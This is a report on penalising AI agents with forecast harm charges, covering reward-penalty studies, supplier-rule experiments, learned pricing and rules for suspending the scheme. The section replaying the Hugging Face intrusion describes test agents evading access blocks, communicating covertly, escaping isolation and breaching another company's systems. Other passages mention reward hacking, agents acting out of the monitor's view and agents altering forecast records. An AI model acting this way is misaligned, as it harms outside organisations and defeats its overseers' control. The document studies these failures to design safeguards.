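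In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents with penalties for actions that a fixed set of rules identified as bad. When they removed the reward for finishing the task and kept only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run. With both the reward and the penalty, agents working at a command line committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 without the penalty, and took about 13 productive actions instead of 4. But they completed only about a tenth of their tasks with or without the penalty, so this test provides little evidence about its effect on finished work. Li works for Pine AI, an AI agent company.

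The company should repeat the test on new tasks after the agent has had time to adapt, and check for harm without relying on the harm model. Early results can mislead. *hacktrace* (2026) found that the effect of penalties on cheating depended on their size and on how long training continued.

### When better forecasts change nothing

Suppose the company tests two harm models on simulated migrations whose risks it knows. In 90 per cent of jobs, skipping the backup has an expected harm of 200. In the other 10 per cent, the database has an unusual file format and the expected harm is 2,000. A backup removes 99 per cent of the risk in either case. The agent skips the backup whenever the charge for skipping is below about 32.

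The old model charges 600 for skipping in ordinary jobs and 20 in jobs with an unusual format. The new model corrects the ordinary charge to 200 but leaves the other at 20. The company also offers the agent harmless jobs, such as moving test data. Both models charge more than the job is worth in 5 per cent of these. All the figures are invented.

| Charges | Average error in the charge for skipping | Harmful choice rate | Drop rate | Expected harm per migration |
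|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 100 per cent | 0 | 380 |
| Old model | 558 | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 202 |
| New model | 198 | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 202 |

The average error falls by almost two-thirds, but the agent makes the same choices. All the improvement is in ordinary jobs, where the old charge was already high enough. The remaining error is in the few jobs that account for nearly all the remaining harm.

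If engineers had left the ordinary charge at 600 and corrected only the unusual one, the average error would have been 360. That is larger than the new model's error, but the agent would have made every backup. The company should therefore look first at the charges for harmful actions that the agent still takes.

If those charges are already high enough, the problem is probably how they reach the agent. The company can check by multiplying the charge by ten in a random sample of simulated tasks. If the agent still doesn't respond, it may be receiving the charge too late, or its score may not include the charge.

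### Agents that read about a penalty

Some companies will tell a language model about a charge without training it on the charge, and the model may then respond in unexpected ways. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, 2026) asked 12 models to choose a supplier under a rule that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one cost $2,800.

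Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule every time when no fine was mentioned. When the instructions mentioned an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, it did so only 34 per cent of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it again followed the rule every time. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, but the drop is much too large to be chance. Five of the other models followed the rule every time under the $2,400 fine.

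Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study in which more parents came late after a day-care centre introduced a fine for late pickups. A small fine can lead people to treat a prohibited act as an option worth paying for. A forecast charge is partly meant to have this effect, since an agent should skip a backup when very little is at risk. But a company that adds charges to an existing rule should compare the rule alone with the rule plus charges of several sizes.

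Penalties between agents may also work differently than they do between people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studies a game in which players contribute to a common fund. Letting players punish one another raised final contributions by about 12 tokens in an earlier human study, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among language models.

### Learned prices and taxes

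Agents trained on a price respond more reliably in simple simulations. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), an agent learned by trial and error to choose between a fast, polluting action and a detour. A fixed subsidy led it to take the detour more often, which reduced pollution and raised total welfare. A price can also work better than an appeal to altruism. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) finds that a tax set by hand sustained a mixed economy of farming and fishing, while telling language models to be altruistic did not.

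Other experiments use learned prices. In *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets*, Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) trained a policymaker to set the prices of four kinds of fish caught by eight learning harvesters. The policymaker's reward gave equal weight to harvesters' income, buyers' welfare, fairness and the state of the fish stocks. The researchers used the market-equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand, as the baseline and repeated each simulation eight times.

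In the main setting, stocks averaged 28.5 per cent below their natural level with the policymaker and 34 per cent below it with market prices. Harvesters and buyers each lost about 7 per cent of their welfare. The effect was larger when fish were scarce:

| Prices | Episodes in which a stock ran out |
|---|---|
| Market equilibrium | 9.79 per cent |
| Policymaker with equal weights | 4.59 per cent |
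| Policymaker rewarded only for healthy stocks | 2.24 per cent |

These gains required the policymaker to set prices that were, on average, 170 to 437 per cent above market prices. Danassis and colleagues then penalised it for departing from market prices, which reduced the gap to between 17 and 20 per cent. They report that this had no significant effect on the original goals. But in their detailed results, stocks with the penalty were 33.6 per cent below the natural level, so almost all of the benefit to the fish had disappeared. A company that limits its charges to make them more acceptable should check whether the limits also remove most of the benefit.

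In *LOPT*, Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained a central planner to tax agents' rewards and redistribute them. In one game, a player can leave a room and earn a reward of 10 only if another player loses 1 by pulling a lever. Agents trained only on their own rewards failed completely, because pulling the lever lowered the puller's reward. With the planner's taxes and redistribution, they quickly reached the highest possible total reward.

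In a harder game, agents earn rewards by picking apples, which stop growing unless an agent clears away waste, a task that earns no reward. The planner learned to tax the pickers and reward the cleaners. Several existing methods did almost as well on a small map with two agents, but on a large map with five, the planner did better than the methods it was tested against.

Neither learned price used a stated forecast of harm. The fish prices responded to observed stocks and fishing effort. Hua and colleagues' planner used a learned estimate of future total reward, which is closer to a forecast, but it produced tax rates rather than probabilities that anyone could check for calibration. It also taxed agents only when they earned a reward, so a harmful step that earned nothing could go untaxed.

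The agents in both studies also gave weight to future rewards. Fishers who look ahead already have some reason to protect the stock, so these results may not apply to short-horizon agents. A learned price can also depend more on how its designers reward the participants than on the harm, as in Ng and colleagues' pollution auction.

### Replaying the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examines how they did it. The incident is useful to replay because there were warning signs, but not everyone had seen them.

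According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, people at OpenAI first noticed in May that agents were gaining access they should not have had. They blocked that access, but the agents kept finding ways around the restrictions. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage and OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, but the leaders handling the outage did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate.

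Forecasters could also have used outside evidence, such as a report METR had published in May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the report, which covered 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some involving escapes from test environments. To estimate a rate from that count, forecasters would also have needed to know how many runs had taken place.

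For the replay, the company could ask forecasters this question using only records from before the test:

> The company runs the cybersecurity test in July with its current isolation. What is the probability that an outside investigator will find, by 31 August, that an agent entered another organisation's systems without permission during the test? If so, what total loss do you expect other organisations to suffer?

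The same question applies to running the test with no network connection and to postponing it. The charge would apply to the decision to run the test, because agents that escaped might also act where the charging system could not monitor them.

The answer may depend on which records forecasters receive. Suppose the loss would be 1 million, and removing the network connection would cost 20,000 and eliminate the risk. Forecasters who know about the events in May might put the risk at 1 in 20, making the charge 50,000, so the company would disconnect the network. If they know only about the outage, they might put it at 1 in 200, and the company would accept the 5,000 charge and run the test with the network connected. These probabilities are invented, but comparing two such replays would show how much it matters whether warnings reach forecasters.

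The scale of the incident was clear only in hindsight. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Hindsight also affects the choice of forecasting question, since someone who didn't know the outcome might have asked about damage to OpenAI's own systems instead. The company should have someone unfamiliar with the incident write the question from the earlier records. AI forecasters should not have later news in their training data or be able to find it through search.

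ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports OpenAI's statement that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", but that doesn't tell us what probability a forecaster should have given in early July. The evidence about the earlier months also comes mainly from OpenAI, because the company limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR's chief scientist told the newspaper that the agents' own reasoning often swayed the AI models helping with the analysis. It could also sway an AI panel in a replay, so the company should test whether the panel's forecasts change when the agents' explanations are removed.

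### When to suspend the scheme

The company should decide in advance what would make it suspend the charges, and give that decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on how much work the agents complete. Any of the following would be a good reason:

- Agents take harmful actions as often with the charge as without it, in a test large enough to detect a useful difference.
- The charge prevents more good than harm. In the migration, skipping a backup loses 168 compared with the best choice, and dropping the job loses 68. A fall of 10 percentage points in skipped backups is therefore no longer worthwhile if dropped jobs rise by more than about 25 points.
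- Average charges fall but independent checks find no fall in harmful actions, which suggests that agents have found actions whose harm the forecasts underestimate.
- A serious loss or near-miss follows an action with a charge close to zero, and the cause could affect other jobs.
- Agents act where the monitor cannot see them, or change the records that forecasters use. The company should stop the agents immediately in this case, without waiting for another test.

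If the company suspends the charges, it should block risky actions or require a person's approval for them until it has fixed the problem and repeated the test.
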